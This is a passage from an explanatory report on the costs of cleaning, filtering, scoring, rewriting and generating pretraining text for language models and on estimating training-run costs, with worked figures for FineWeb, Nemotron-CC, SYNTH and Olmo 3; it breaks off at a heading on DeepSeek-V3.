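Ettinger and colleagues don't report what deduplication cost, but other measurements allow a rough estimate. *SEDD* (2025), which proposes moving this work to graphics cards, timed a program running on ordinary processors as it deduplicated 100 GB of news articles. With 64 logical cores and 128 hash functions, the program took 5.9 hours, 86 per cent of it spent computing signatures. That is about 3,800 logical core-hours per terabyte.

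Olmo 3's 12.7 billion documents would come to about 55 TB if they were as long on average as the ones that survived. At the speed reported in *SEDD* and the price Ettinger and colleagues paid for their machines, finding the near-duplicates would cost about $18,000. This estimate could be well off in either direction, because Ettinger and colleagues used signatures more than twice as long as those in *SEDD* and a newer program. Filtering and near-duplicate removal together would cost about $30,000, or roughly 1 per cent of the $2.75 million that Ettinger and colleagues give as the cost of training the 32-billion-parameter model.

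### Slow and fast pipelines

Filtering costs also depend on the software. *FLUX* (March 2026) benchmarks three sets of filters on identical rented servers with 32 processors. All three processed text from the same 10,000 WARC files, about a tenth of a crawl.

| Pipeline | Input text | Running time | Processor-hours | Processor-hours per TB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCLM | 1.20 TB | 11 h 7 min | 356 | 296 |
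| FineWeb | 0.60 TB | 5 h 39 min | 181 | 301 |
| FLUX | 1.03 TB | 1 h 31 min | 48.5 | 47 |

By these figures FLUX is about six times as efficient as either of the others, though its developers ran the test themselves. The amounts of input text also differ, presumably because each pipeline extracts text in its own way, so the comparison per terabyte is a little misleading. FineWeb's extraction program discards more of each page, so its filters have half as much text to process. Per web page, FineWeb costs half as much to filter as DCLM, and FLUX is less than four times as efficient as FineWeb.

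FLUX's speed did not reduce quality in its developers' own tests. After deduplication, it kept 27.2 billion tokens, compared with 24.8 billion for DCLM's filters and 24.5 billion for FineWeb's. Models with 530 million parameters scored about one point higher when trained on FLUX's text. The FLUX paper attributes this partly to deleting only the bad lines from documents that other pipelines would discard entirely.

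The differences are small in dollar terms. At the $2 an hour assumed earlier for a server of this kind, filtering a full crawl would cost about $220 with DCLM's rules, $110 with FineWeb's and $30 with FLUX's. Filtering 104 crawls with DCLM's rules would cost about $23,000, twice what Ettinger and colleagues paid for a modified version of the same rules. Extraction can matter more than the choice of filtering rules. Trafilatura, FineWeb's extraction program, needed 47 hours for 10,000 WARC files, more than eight times as long as FineWeb's filters took.

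The energy bill is small too. *A Holistic Assessment of the Carbon Footprint of Noor* (Lakim, Almazrouei and colleagues, 2022) adds up the electricity used by an Arabic language model project that was still under way. The Noor team processed 21 crawls, plus a smaller collection of its own, on a cluster with 768 processor cores. Removing duplicates, identifying languages and scoring quality took 381 hours and an estimated 2.35 megawatt-hours (MWh), or about $235 of electricity at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. Training the four Noor models took 41.6 MWh, about 18 times as much.

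The Noor team's pipeline identified 176 languages and scored quality in 48 of them. The team kept the results for all languages, not just Arabic, and they total 25 TB. Other projects could start from those files, which would spread the cost further.

### Who still finds it hard

For an organisation that can afford to train a model the size of Olmo 3, the cost of cleaning is negligible. Cleaning is harder for teams that have no cluster, have to keep a corpus up to date, or work in smaller languages.

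A team with one ordinary server can filter a crawl in a few days, but deduplicating across many crawls needs drives and memory that the team may not have. Renting a suitable machine for a few weeks costs a few thousand dollars. Teams often repeat the work as they find mistakes in their rules, and each repetition adds to the cost.

Keeping a corpus current poses a similar problem, because a builder must compare each month's crawl with everything already in the corpus. As the corpus grows, the usual tools rebuild their tables or scan ever longer lists of candidates. *FOLD* (2026) describes a system that searches an index of the documents already accepted and limits how much of it each search covers. In tests on four collections, including Common Crawl, the system's speed stayed stable as the corpus grew.

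Smaller languages yield much less text for the same work. Vinagre and colleagues built their European Portuguese corpus from 5.4 billion records in the Portuguese web archive and ended with 24.6 million documents, about one in 220. For Olmo 3 the figure was one in 26. The archive revisits news sites daily, so removing near-duplicates within each collection cut 731 million documents to 148 million. That stage ran on the Barcelona supercomputer as 100 parallel jobs with eight processors each and 1.6 TB of memory in total. A university group without access to such a machine would have to rent the equivalent.

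Vinagre and colleagues also had to adapt tools built for larger languages. Most Portuguese text online is Brazilian, so they removed pages with Brazilian addresses before extracting any text, then used a language classifier that separates Brazilian from European Portuguese. They found that standard filters were discarding good pages because of stray menu lines. When they deleted short and repeated lines before filtering, 19 per cent more documents passed in a test on one collection. They also tried running a neural quality classifier before the filters, but dropped it because it kept only 0.4 per cent more documents and took much longer.

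Processing text in the smallest languages costs almost nothing, but little text is available. *SomaliWeb v1* had 1.08 million documents before near-duplicate removal and 964,000 after it, about one for every 10,000 documents in Olmo 3's web text.

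## Filtering and rewriting text with AI models

Rules can filter out a page of menus or a page in the wrong language, but they can't distinguish a clear explanation of photosynthesis from a fluent hotel advertisement. Builders therefore use AI models to score text and drop the worst of it. They also use models to rewrite text, generate new text from it, and extract text from scanned pages. Most of this work runs on the same chips as training, so it costs far more per document than applying rules.

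### How a quality classifier works

A quality classifier is a small model that scores every document. A common way to build one is to have a large model label a sample of pages and then train the small model to predict those labels. Hugging Face did this for FineWeb-Edu, a subset of FineWeb chosen for its educational value.

Penedo and colleagues gave 460,000 random pages to Llama 3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, and asked it to score each page from 0 to 5. They told it to add up points for separate criteria, and to concentrate on grade-school and middle-school knowledge so that it would not simply favour scientific abstracts. They then used 410,000 of the scores to train the small model. The small model consists of an existing embedding model, which turns a page into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and a simple formula that turns those numbers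 into a score. Only the formula needed training. They tested the small model on the other 50,000 pages by having it pick out those Llama had scored 3 or higher. Its F1 score, which counts both missed pages and false alarms, was 82 per cent.

The small model scored all 15 trillion tokens of FineWeb in 6,000 GPU-hours. That would cost $12,000 at $2 an hour, the rate implied by Ettinger and colleagues' training bill for Olmo 3. Scoring the same tokens with Llama 3 70B would have taken about 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP, at two operations per parameter for each token. At the speed of Li and colleagues' larger training runs, that is 1.4 million GPU-hours, about as many as it took to train the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.

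Penedo and colleagues kept the pages that scored at least 3, discarding 91 per cent of the text and leaving 1.3 trillion tokens. They then trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 350 billion tokens from each dataset. FineWeb-Edu raised the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of school and university subjects, from 33 to 37 per cent. On ARC, a set of grade-school science questions, the score rose from 46 to 57 per cent.

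The filter also changed the mix of topics. FineWeb-Edu has a larger share of pages on education, history and politics than FineWeb, and a smaller share on business, entertainment and travel. A model trained on FineWeb-Edu was better at predicting Wikipedia articles, academic papers and code, but worse at predicting ordinary web pages and social media posts.

### A cheaper classifier

Li and colleagues got good results from fastText, a much simpler program that scores a document by its words and word pairs and runs on ordinary processors. They trained it on about 400,000 documents, half of them good examples and half random web pages, so they didn't need a large model to write labels.

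FastText was compared with six other methods by training models with 1.4 billion parameters on the text that each one selected. FastText gave the best combined benchmark score, 30.2, against 28.6 when a language model judged each page directly and 27.5 with no quality filter. The results also depended heavily on the examples of good text used to train fastText. A seven-billion-parameter model scored 41.0 when those examples were instructions and answers plus popular posts from a Reddit forum for simple explanations, and 35.7 when they were Wikipedia articles.

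Stricter filtering also raised the score, from 38.7 when Li and colleagues kept the top 20 per cent of documents to 39.8 at 15 per cent and 41.0 at 10 per cent, the strictest setting in that comparison. They used the 10 per cent cut for DCLM-Baseline, a dataset of 3.8 trillion tokens. A seven-billion-parameter model trained mostly on this dataset scored 64 per cent on MMLU. Meta's Llama 3 8B scored 66 per cent with 6.6 times as much training compute.

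For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues spent about $2,780 scoring 38.7 billion documents on ordinary processors. If those documents were as long on average as the ones that survived deduplication, they held about 32 trillion tokens, and scoring cost roughly $90 per trillion tokens. FineWeb-Edu's neural classifier cost about $800 per trillion.

The extra money may not buy a better dataset. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, a 2025 paper from Apple, compares fastText with neural classifiers of 85 million and 302 million parameters trained for the same job. The larger neural classifier predicted the labels with 82 per cent accuracy, against 75 per cent for fastText. But seven-billion-parameter models scored 61.6 when trained on text it selected and 62.2 when trained on text fastText selected. The researchers had no explanation for this.

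### What the filters gained and what they threw away

Filters that do equally well on benchmarks can select very different pages. In *Nemotron-CC*, Su, Kong and colleagues (2025) ran the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM classifiers over the same crawl. Only 10 per cent of the documents that either classifier rated highly were rated highly by both. A developer who uses a single classifier therefore discards a lot of text that another good classifier would keep.

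Su and colleagues at the chip company Nvidia combined three classifiers. Two were neural models built like FineWeb-Edu's, each trained on labels from a different large model, and the third was DCLM's fastText classifier. Each document received the highest of its three scores. The combination rated 25 per cent of the text as high quality, compared with 9 to 14 per cent for each classifier alone, and models trained on the larger selection did slightly better on average. They also found that ordinary rule-based filters had been removing 18 per cent of the high-quality text, so they applied those rules only to documents with lower scores.

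They then trained eight-billion-parameter models on a trillion tokens each, with 73 per cent of the text from the dataset under test and the rest from a fixed mixture of other sources.

| Dataset | Total tokens | Unique web tokens | MMLU | Average of ten tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.3 trillion | 0.2 trillion | 42.9 | 53.2 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 3.8 trillion | 1.0 trillion | 53.4 | 57.0 |
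| Nemotron-CC | 6.3 trillion | 4.4 trillion | 53.0 | 57.8 |
| Nemotron-CC, best part | 1.1 trillion | 0.6 trillion | 59.0 | 60.1 |

Unique tokens are those left after removing near-duplicates across the whole dataset. By this count, about 80 per cent of FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-Baseline is repetition. The test put FineWeb-Edu at a disadvantage, because the model had to train on its 0.2 trillion unique tokens several times. Nemotron-CC as a whole performed about as well as DCLM-Baseline and has four times as much unique text, which matters most in long training runs.

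Filtering saves training compute worth many times what the filtering costs. In the Apple paper's fitted curves, unfiltered text took 2.6 times as much compute to reach the same average accuracy as text chosen by DCLM's classifier. A run that costs $100,000 on filtered text would therefore cost $260,000 on unfiltered text. The saving varies widely by subject, from tenfold on easy science questions to nothing on a test of physical common sense.

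Benchmark scores can also overstate a filter's quality. The Apple researchers built one to find pages resembling the questions in ten well-known benchmarks. Models trained on the pages it selected scored highest on those ten tests, at 66.5 per cent against 64.8 for models trained on the selections of DCLM's classifier. On 39 other tests they scored 44.2, the same as models trained on unfiltered text and two points below those trained on the DCLM classifier's selections. Most builders choose their filters by benchmark scores, so a milder version of this problem probably affects other datasets too.

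### The best filter depends on the training budget

A strict filter leaves better but less varied text, and whether that helps depends on how much compute the trainer has. The Apple researchers trained models on the top 3, 10, 30 and 100 per cent of Nemotron-CC, ranked by their benchmark-based filter, and fitted curves to the results. The 3 per cent cut was best when compute was limited, and looser cuts overtook it one after another as compute increased. They argue that small models need the most useful pages, while larger ones can also learn from noisier, more diverse text.

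The best percentage to keep, F, rises with training compute, C, measured in FLOP. The researchers fitted one formula for Nemotron-CC and another for DCLM-RefinedWeb, a lightly filtered pool of 24 trillion tokens:

F = 4 × 10^-5 × C^0.25 on Nemotron-CC

F = 6 × 10^-3 × C^0.14 on DCLM-RefinedWeb

Ten times more compute therefore multiplies the best share by 1.8 on Nemotron-CC and by 1.4 on DCLM-RefinedWeb.

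| Training compute (FLOP) | Best share of Nemotron-CC | Best share of DCLM-RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 4% | 4% |
| 10^21 | 7% | 5% |
| 10^22 | 13% | 7% |
| 10^23 | 22% | 10% |

The paper gives 30 and 10 per cent as the best shares at 10^23 FLOP because these are the closest of the settings the researchers tried. The largest runs behind the curves used about 6 × 10^21 FLOP, so the last row is an extrapolation. The pools may differ because Nemotron-CC is cleaner. Its makers removed near-duplicates across all crawls and rewrote some of the worst pages, so a looser filter lets in less low-quality text.

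A small trainer with 10^21 FLOP, or about 1,000 GPU-hours, should use a very strict filter. It needs so few tokens that it won't run out of good text, and it can download a dataset that someone else has already filtered.

Large trainers have a harder choice about how strictly to filter. At 10^23 FLOP, the curves suggest a model of about 39 billion parameters trained on about 430 billion tokens. The top tenth of Nemotron-CC alone has 630 billion, so the case for looser filtering at this size doesn't depend on a shortage of text. But developers usually train for much longer than the curves suggest, often on 15 trillion tokens. A model would then train on that top tenth about 24 times, and Su and colleagues cite evidence that repetition brings diminishing returns after about four passes. This shortage gives large trainers a second reason to keep more text.

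The best share depends more on the size of the model than on the length of the run. When the Apple researchers held the model at 6.6 billion parameters and added only tokens, the best share grew much more slowly, and 30 per cent never became the best choice below 10^24 FLOP. A company training a small model for a long time should therefore still filter strictly, at least until repetition starts to hurt. The formulas are of little use far beyond the tested range. For a run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP, they give a best share of 94 per cent for one pool and 22 per cent for the other.

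### Rewriting web text

Developers who run short of good text can make more by having a language model rephrase existing pages, which is called synthetic rewriting. Rephrasing needs a smaller model than writing from scratch, because the facts are already on the page.

For Nemotron-CC, Su and colleagues had Mistral NeMo, a model with 12 billion parameters, rewrite 403 billion tokens of low-quality web text once, in the style of Wikipedia, to remove noise and errors. They ran 451 billion tokens of high-quality text through five prompts, which asked for a Wikipedia-style version, questions with answers, a short summary, an extract of the facts and a list of key points. The model tended to oversimplify long passages, so they split documents into pieces of at most 2,000 tokens. The output came to 1.9 trillion tokens. They didn't rewrite the medium-quality text because they lacked the time and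 resources.

The gains were modest. Rewriting the low-quality text raised the average score of eight-billion-parameter models from 52.5 to 54.0, although MMLU fell by a point. In a second test, replacing four of eight passes over the high-quality text with synthetic versions raised the average from 55.8 to 56.7. Su and colleagues didn't check whether the rewritten text was still accurate, and they suggest that errors introduced by the rewriting model may explain why some scores fell.

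These gains took a lot of computing. The model processed about 2.7 trillion input tokens, counting the high-quality text five times, and generated 1.9 trillion. At two operations per parameter per token, that is about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP, or 72,000 GPU-hours at the speed of Li and colleagues' larger training runs. The actual GPU-hours could be higher because generating text one token at a time usually uses chips less fully than training does, though Su and colleagues used a low-precision number format that speeds up the arithmetic.

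### Generating a whole corpus

*It's All Training* (September 2026) describes SYNTH, a corpus made entirely of generated text. Its developers, led by the company Pleias, wanted to use it to teach a model facts, reasoning and how to follow instructions in a single stage. Most developers use separate stages.

The developers started from 58,698 Wikipedia articles, mostly ones that Wikipedia's editors list as important. They used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a commercial model, to write a few tens of thousands of examples, and trained smaller models on them. One smaller model writes questions about a passage. Another receives the question, the passage and a related passage, and writes an answer and the reasoning behind it. The developers put every passage through this process about 100 times, varying the type of question, the difficulty, the language and the imagined reader. A fifth of the questions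 have a false premise, an ambiguity or some other flaw, so that models trained on the data learn not to answer everything with confidence. The result is almost 80 billion tokens.

Producing the final corpus took 6,145 GPU-hours, or about $12,300 at $2 an hour. The whole project, including trial versions and test models, took 16,044 GPU-hours. Neither figure includes the 81,264 calls to Gemini, which returned 133 million tokens. At an assumed $10 per million tokens, that output would cost about $1,300, adding little to the total.

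For a small model, however, 6,145 GPU-hours is a lot. The developers trained a model with about 600 million parameters on SYNTH and two identical ones, one on English Wikipedia and one on educational PDFs. In the table below, they count a quarter of the GPU-hours used to generate SYNTH toward the SYNTH model because they trained four models on the corpus.

| Training data | Training (GPU-hours) | Share of generation | Total |
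|---|---|---|---|
| SYNTH | 843 | 1,536 | 2,379 |
| English Wikipedia | 945 | none | 945 |
| Educational PDFs | 1,019 | none | 1,019 |

If the developers had trained only this one model, generation would have made up 88 per cent of the total cost. About 35 models of this size would have to share the corpus for each to cost as little as the one trained on PDFs. This comparison favours the PDFs because it leaves out the cost of converting them to text.

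The SYNTH model did much better for the money on the developers' tests. It averaged 42 per cent on 22 multiple-choice benchmarks, compared with 26 and 25 per cent for the other two models, even though those had received extra training in answering questions. Neither is a strong comparison, though, because neither trained on a broad, filtered crawl, and the Wikipedia model trained on the same 9 billion tokens about 17 times. SYNTH also covers a narrow range of facts. When the developers asked their largest SYNTH model about Wikipedia subjects missing from the corpus, it declined to answer 67 per cent of the time. When it did answer, 62 per cent of its checkable statements were correct, compared with 81 per cent for a similar model trained on web text.

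### Converting PDFs

Scanned documents need a different kind of model. Hugging Face's *FinePDFs* (2025) describes a corpus of about three trillion tokens from PDFs in Common Crawl. Its builders turned to PDFs after largely using up the archive's web pages. PDFs make up only 0.6 per cent of a crawl, but they are long and dense.

PDFs are hard to read because they contain instructions for drawing characters at certain positions and little information about paragraphs or reading order. Simple programs extract the characters and guess the paragraphs and reading order. More careful ones first use a small model to find the columns, tables and headings. Vision models transcribe an image of each page, which is the only one of these methods that works on scans. They handle tables and mathematics best, but sometimes invent names or whole pages.

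The costs below are based on Hugging Face's timings and on prices of 8.6 cents per processor-hour, which Ettinger and colleagues paid, and $2 per GPU-hour. They are calculated as if each processor program ran on a single processor.

| Method | Program | Speed | Cost per million pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple extraction | pypdfium2 | 0.004 seconds a page | $0.10 |
| Extraction with layout rules | PyMuPDF4LLM | 0.19 seconds a page | $4.50 |
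| Small layout model | Docling, sped up | 1.4 seconds a page | $33 |
| Vision model | RolmOCR on one H100 | 5.2 pages a second | $107 |

Hugging Face had 1.29 billion PDFs. If they averaged six pages, like the 250 documents in its speed test, the vision model would have needed about 420,000 GPU-hours, or $840,000, to extract their text. Hugging Face could not afford this, so it trained a small classifier to find the PDFs that needed the vision model, mostly scans, and used Docling for the rest.

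Hugging Face tried to download again 303 million of the PDFs that Common Crawl had truncated, and recovered 137 million usable files totaling 826 TB. Storing them on Amazon S3 would cost about $16,700 a month.

### Removing hazardous text

Some developers filter text for safety. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents that could help someone make a biological weapon, to see whether models trained without them would stay ignorant of the subject. Whether the ignorance lasts matters most for open-weight models, because anyone can download and retrain them.

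A cheap keyword filter, run on ordinary processors, selected the documents to send to a more expensive neural classifier. The filter checked every document, and only about 8 per cent contained at least two of the keywords. The classifier then separated the hazardous documents in this group from harmless biology.

O'Brien and colleagues estimate that running the classifier took 0.83 per cent as many FLOP as training the model. The model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens, which takes 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP by the usual formula, so the classifier used roughly 2 × 10^20. Running it on every document would have taken about 10 per cent as many FLOP as training.

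Filtering looks larger relative to training when measured in GPU-hours, probably because the chips were idle or lightly used for much of the filtering run, for instance during the keyword search. The run took about a day and a half on 80 H100s, or 2,880 GPU-hours. At the speed of Li and colleagues' runs, training the model would take about 14,500 GPU-hours, so filtering used about a fifth as many. A developer who rents chips by the hour pays for the time they are idle or lightly used as well.

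The filter worked well for its price. Models trained on the filtered text scored as well on general tests as models trained on unfiltered text. They also resisted learning the missing knowledge during 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of hazardous text. They could still use dangerous information when someone put it in the prompt.

### When data work stops being a rounding error

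Cleaning text with rules costs about 1 per cent as much as a training run the size of Olmo 3's. Scoring it with a neural classifier can cost about as much as cleaning with rules or nearly as much as the training itself, depending on the size of the run. A trainer who keeps 5 per cent of the text has to score 20 tokens for every one used in training. Scoring therefore costs more relative to training when the model is small, because a small model needs little compute for each training token.

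The table below estimates the cost of scoring enough new text for one run, using FineWeb-Edu's speed of 400 GPU-hours per trillion tokens and the best shares for DCLM-RefinedWeb.

| Training run | Training (GPU-hours) | Share kept | Text to score | Scoring (GPU-hours) | Scoring relative to training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters, 144 billion tokens | 1,200 | 5% | 2.9 trillion | 1,150 | 96% |
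| 6.9 billion parameters, 276 billion tokens | 7,300 | 7% | 3.9 trillion | 1,600 | 22% |
| 32 billion parameters, 5.9 trillion tokens | 1.4 million | 14% | 42 trillion | 17,000 | 1% |

FastText would cut these scoring costs by about nine-tenths, which makes scoring cheap for almost everyone.

Generating text has no comparable shortcut. SYNTH's developers produced about 13 million tokens per GPU-hour, while FineWeb-Edu's classifier scored 2.5 billion, nearly 200 times as many. At SYNTH's speed, the 1.9 trillion synthetic tokens in Nemotron-CC would have taken about 146,000 GPU-hours, twice the earlier estimate of 72,000. The two estimates amount to 5 to 11 per cent of the compute for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, and two to five times the compute needed to train an eight-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens. Rewriting this much text would take less than 1 per cent of training compute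 only for runs of more than about 10^25 FLOP, and developers with that much compute can also rewrite far more text.

Small groups working in English can avoid most of these costs because FineWeb-Edu, DCLM-Baseline, Nemotron-CC and several of the classifiers are free to download. The savings are smaller in other languages. Su and colleagues and the Apple researchers tested their methods only on English, so a group building a Portuguese or Somali corpus may have to pay for its own labels, scoring and rewriting, with fewer model builders to share the cost.

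## The cost of one training run

Once the text is ready, the cost of a training run depends on the size of the model, the number of tokens, and the speed and price of the chips. The estimate takes three steps:

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

GPU-hours = FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600)

cost = GPU-hours × price per hour

The estimates below assume an H100 GPU running at 40 per cent utilisation and priced at $2 an hour. Its peak speed is 989 trillion operations a second in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that many developers use for training. At 40 per cent utilisation, it performs 1.42 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour (3,600 seconds), so a run of 10^24 FLOP costs about $1.4 million.

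Training runs fall well short of peak speed because chips spend much of their time fetching numbers from memory and exchanging results with other chips. Forty per cent of peak is realistic for a well-run project. Ettinger and colleagues measured 43 per cent for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 and 41 per cent for the 32-billion-parameter version, after writing custom code for some of the heaviest operations.

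The formula gives 8,000 GPU-hours for a run that took Li and colleagues 7,300, but only 14 for one that took them 26. The second estimate is low because the formula assumes that chips work about twice as efficiently as they did in that run.

### One pass over the Pile and one over FineWeb

| | The Pile | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 300 billion | 15 trillion |
| Model size | 20 billion parameters | 500 billion parameters |
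| FLOP | 3.6 × 10^22 | 4.5 × 10^25 |
| GPU-hours | 25,000 | 32 million |
| Cost at $2 an hour | $50,000 | $63 million |
| Time on 1,024 chips | 1 day | 3.5 years |

The smaller model is the same size as EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX-20B. A pass that includes the Pile's repeated sources, about 395 billion tokens, would cost about $67,000.

The FineWeb run costs 1,250 times as much as the Pile run, because its corpus is 50 times as large and its model 25 times as large. Training on FineWeb once costs as much as storing the corpus on Amazon S3 for about 4,000 years.

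In the formula, the number of chips affects the time but not the cost. The Pile run would take one chip 2.9 years or a thousand chips about a day, for the same $50,000. Finishing the FineWeb run in three months would take about 14,600 chips. In practice, large clusters lose some efficiency because more chips have to exchange results and a chip failure is more likely on any given day.

### What a GPU-hour costs now

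The $2 rate is now somewhat low. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives an H100 price of $2.95 an hour on 28 November 2026. At that price the Pile run would cost about $75,000 and the FineWeb run about $93 million.

Rental prices fell steeply before they began to rise again. The index described in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, which averages H100 prices across many cloud companies, fell from $6.62 in the second half of 2023 to $2.79 in July 2025. It then barely moved until March 2026, but the price of a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. By February 2026 no H100s were available to rent on demand.

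The rental price of an H100 also depends on how it is measured. In mid-October 2026, an index of completed rentals stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus of servers, so the price may fall again.

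Newer chips are faster but cost more per hour. EconoTimes puts Nvidia's B200 at $9.52 an hour in late November, 3.2 times the price of an H100. A B200 would have to do more than 3.2 times as much useful work per hour as an H100 to make a run cheaper.

The $2 rate is still useful for comparisons because the published costs of both Olmo 3 and DeepSeek-V3 use it. It is also fairly close to what a large customer might pay, since a developer who needs thousands of chips for months would usually sign a contract. In April 2026, one-year contracts typically cost between $2.10 and $2.70 an hour.

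### Why a larger corpus calls for a larger model

One could also train a 20-billion-parameter model on FineWeb for about $2.5 million. The FineWeb example uses a larger model because of Chinchilla scaling, a 2022 result named after the model that tested it.

FLOP depend on parameters multiplied by tokens, so a developer with a fixed budget can have a larger model or more training text, but not both. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, looked for the best split. They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They then fitted a formula to each model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token:

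loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is again the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. E is the loss that no model could remove, because text is not perfectly predictable. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the training text grows. A developer who puts the whole budget into a huge model makes the second term tiny but leaves the third large, so the best run balances model size against the amount of text.

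The fitted formula implies that the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.46, and the best number of tokens as compute to the power 0.54. Two other analyses of the runs gave powers within 0.01 of one half. With ten times the compute, the best model and its training text are therefore both about three times as large.

By contrast, a 2020 paper by Kaplan and colleagues had recommended using a tenfold increase in compute to make the model 5.5 times larger and the training text only 1.8 times larger. Developers followed this pattern, and most of the largest models, including GPT-3 and DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter Gopher, were trained on about 300 billion tokens regardless of their size. The Pile, with roughly 300 billion tokens, therefore seemed large enough in 2020.

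Hoffmann and colleagues tested their result by training Chinchilla with about the same compute as Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters, a quarter as many as Gopher, and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens instead of 300 billion. It scored 67.6 per cent on MMLU, compared with 60.0 for Gopher. By the cost formula, either run would cost about $800,000 today.

The rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter comes from this result. Substituting it into the FLOP formula gives

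FLOP ≈ 6 × N × 20N = 120 × N²

so doubling the size of the model quadruples the cost. The table takes Hoffmann and colleagues' estimates of the best number of tokens for each model size and adds the cost at $2 an hour.

| Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 1.2 × 10^20 | $170 |
| 10 billion | 205 billion | 1.2 × 10^22 | $17,000 |
| 67 billion | 1.5 trillion | 5.8 × 10^23 | $810,000 |
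| 175 billion | 3.7 trillion | 3.9 × 10^24 | $5.4 million |
| 520 billion | 11 trillion | 3.4 × 10^25 | $48 million |
| 1 trillion | 21 trillion | 1.3 × 10^26 | $180 million |
| 10 trillion | 216 trillion | 1.3 × 10^28 | $18 billion |

The run in the last row would need nearly as much text as all of DCLM-Pool before cleaning. It is also far beyond the evidence, because the largest of the 400 models had 16 billion parameters and the only comparable runs at a larger scale were Chinchilla and Gopher. Hoffmann and colleagues also saw signs that their method overestimates the best model size at large compute budgets.

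The ratio of 20 also varies. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate the result, cites later work which found that the best number of tokens per parameter is lower when the text is better. A developer who filters strictly can therefore train a somewhat larger model for the same money.

### Training small models for longer

Most developers no longer aim for the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues worked out how to get the best model from a given amount of training compute, but developers also pay for computing each time someone uses the model, and a smaller model is cheaper to run. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, explains that developers train small models far past that ratio for this reason. Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter version was trained on about 170 tokens per parameter, and its 7-billion-parameter version on about 850.

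The extra training costs more than training a larger model to the same quality, but it still improves the model. *More Compute Is What You Need* (2024) notes that Meta's Llama 3 models performed very well when trained on ten times as many tokens as the Chinchilla rule recommends. Its preliminary results suggest that performance depends mostly on total compute and much less on how a developer divides it between parameters and tokens.

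If the model grows in proportion to the corpus, the cost of training on the whole corpus grows with the square of the number of tokens. If the model stays the same size, the cost grows only in proportion to the tokens. One pass over FineWeb would cost about $880,000 for a model with 7 billion parameters, $4 million for one with 32 billion, and $63 million for one with 500 billion. A group with a million dollars can therefore train on all of FineWeb, but only with a small model.

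### Testing the formula on Olmo 3

Olmo 3 is a good test because Ettinger and colleagues published both the speed of the run and the time it took. The main training stage of the 32-billion-parameter model, pretraining, used 5.5 trillion tokens and took 1.06 × 10^24 FLOP. By the formula, that is about 740,000 GPU-hours, or $1.5 million.

Each chip processed 1,960 tokens a second at full speed. At that rate the run would have taken

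5.5 trillion ÷ (1,960 × 3,600) ≈ 780,000 GPU-hours.

This is 5 per cent more than the formula gives. Counting six FLOP per parameter per token gives a utilisation of 38 per cent, slightly below the assumed 40. Ettinger and colleagues report 41 per cent, probably because they include some operations that this count leaves out.

The actual run took longer still. It used 512 chips for about 9.5 days and 1,024 chips for another 35 days:

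(512 × 9.5 + 1,024 × 35) × 24 ≈ 977,000 GPU-hours.

The gap of 197,000 GPU-hours would cost about $395,000 at $2 an hour. Ettinger and colleagues attribute the lost time to restarts after crashes and other engineering problems that kept the run below full speed. A failure on one chip can stop all the others, and the run then has to restart from its last saved copy and repeat the work done since. Averaged over the whole period, each chip did about 300 trillion useful operations a second, or 30 per cent of its peak. A developer with a similar cluster should budget for 30 per cent of peak instead of 40, which raises the estimate by a third.

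Pretraining was also only part of the cost. Ettinger and colleagues had reserved the cluster for the project, so they included all 56 days in the total. Those days divide into these stages.

| Stage | Days | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, on half the cluster | 9.5 | 117,000 | $230,000 |
| The other half in the same days | 9.5 | 117,000 | $230,000 |
| Pretraining, on the whole cluster | 35 | 860,000 | $1,720,000 |
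| Midtraining | 1.5 | 37,000 | $74,000 |
| Training on long documents | 1 | 25,000 | $49,000 |
| Post-training | 9 | 221,000 | $440,000 |
| Total | 56 | 1,376,000 | $2,750,000 |

Midtraining is a short stage that uses 100 billion tokens of selected text, much of it mathematics, code and questions with answers. Ettinger and colleagues ran it twice in parallel and merged the resulting models. Post-training teaches the model to reason step by step and respond to instructions.

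Post-training took nine days, partly because its theory is less developed, so the team had to repeat each stage with different settings. In the first stage they tried four learning rates, which control how much the model changes at each step, running each on 256 chips for 36 hours. Evaluating and merging the results took another 12 hours. The second stage's runs took about 18 hours, but an unstable cluster stretched the stage over several days. The last stage took about five days, at least one of which was lost to similar problems.

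The total of $2.75 million is nearly twice the formula's $1.5 million. It still excludes cleaning the text, which would add about 1 per cent, and the smaller models on which the team developed its recipe. Including Olmo 3.1, an improved version for which the team continued the last stage for another 21 days on 224 chips, would add about $226,000. At the November 2026 price of $2.95 an hour, the 56 days alone would cost about $4.1 million.

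### DeepSeek-V3's $5.576 million

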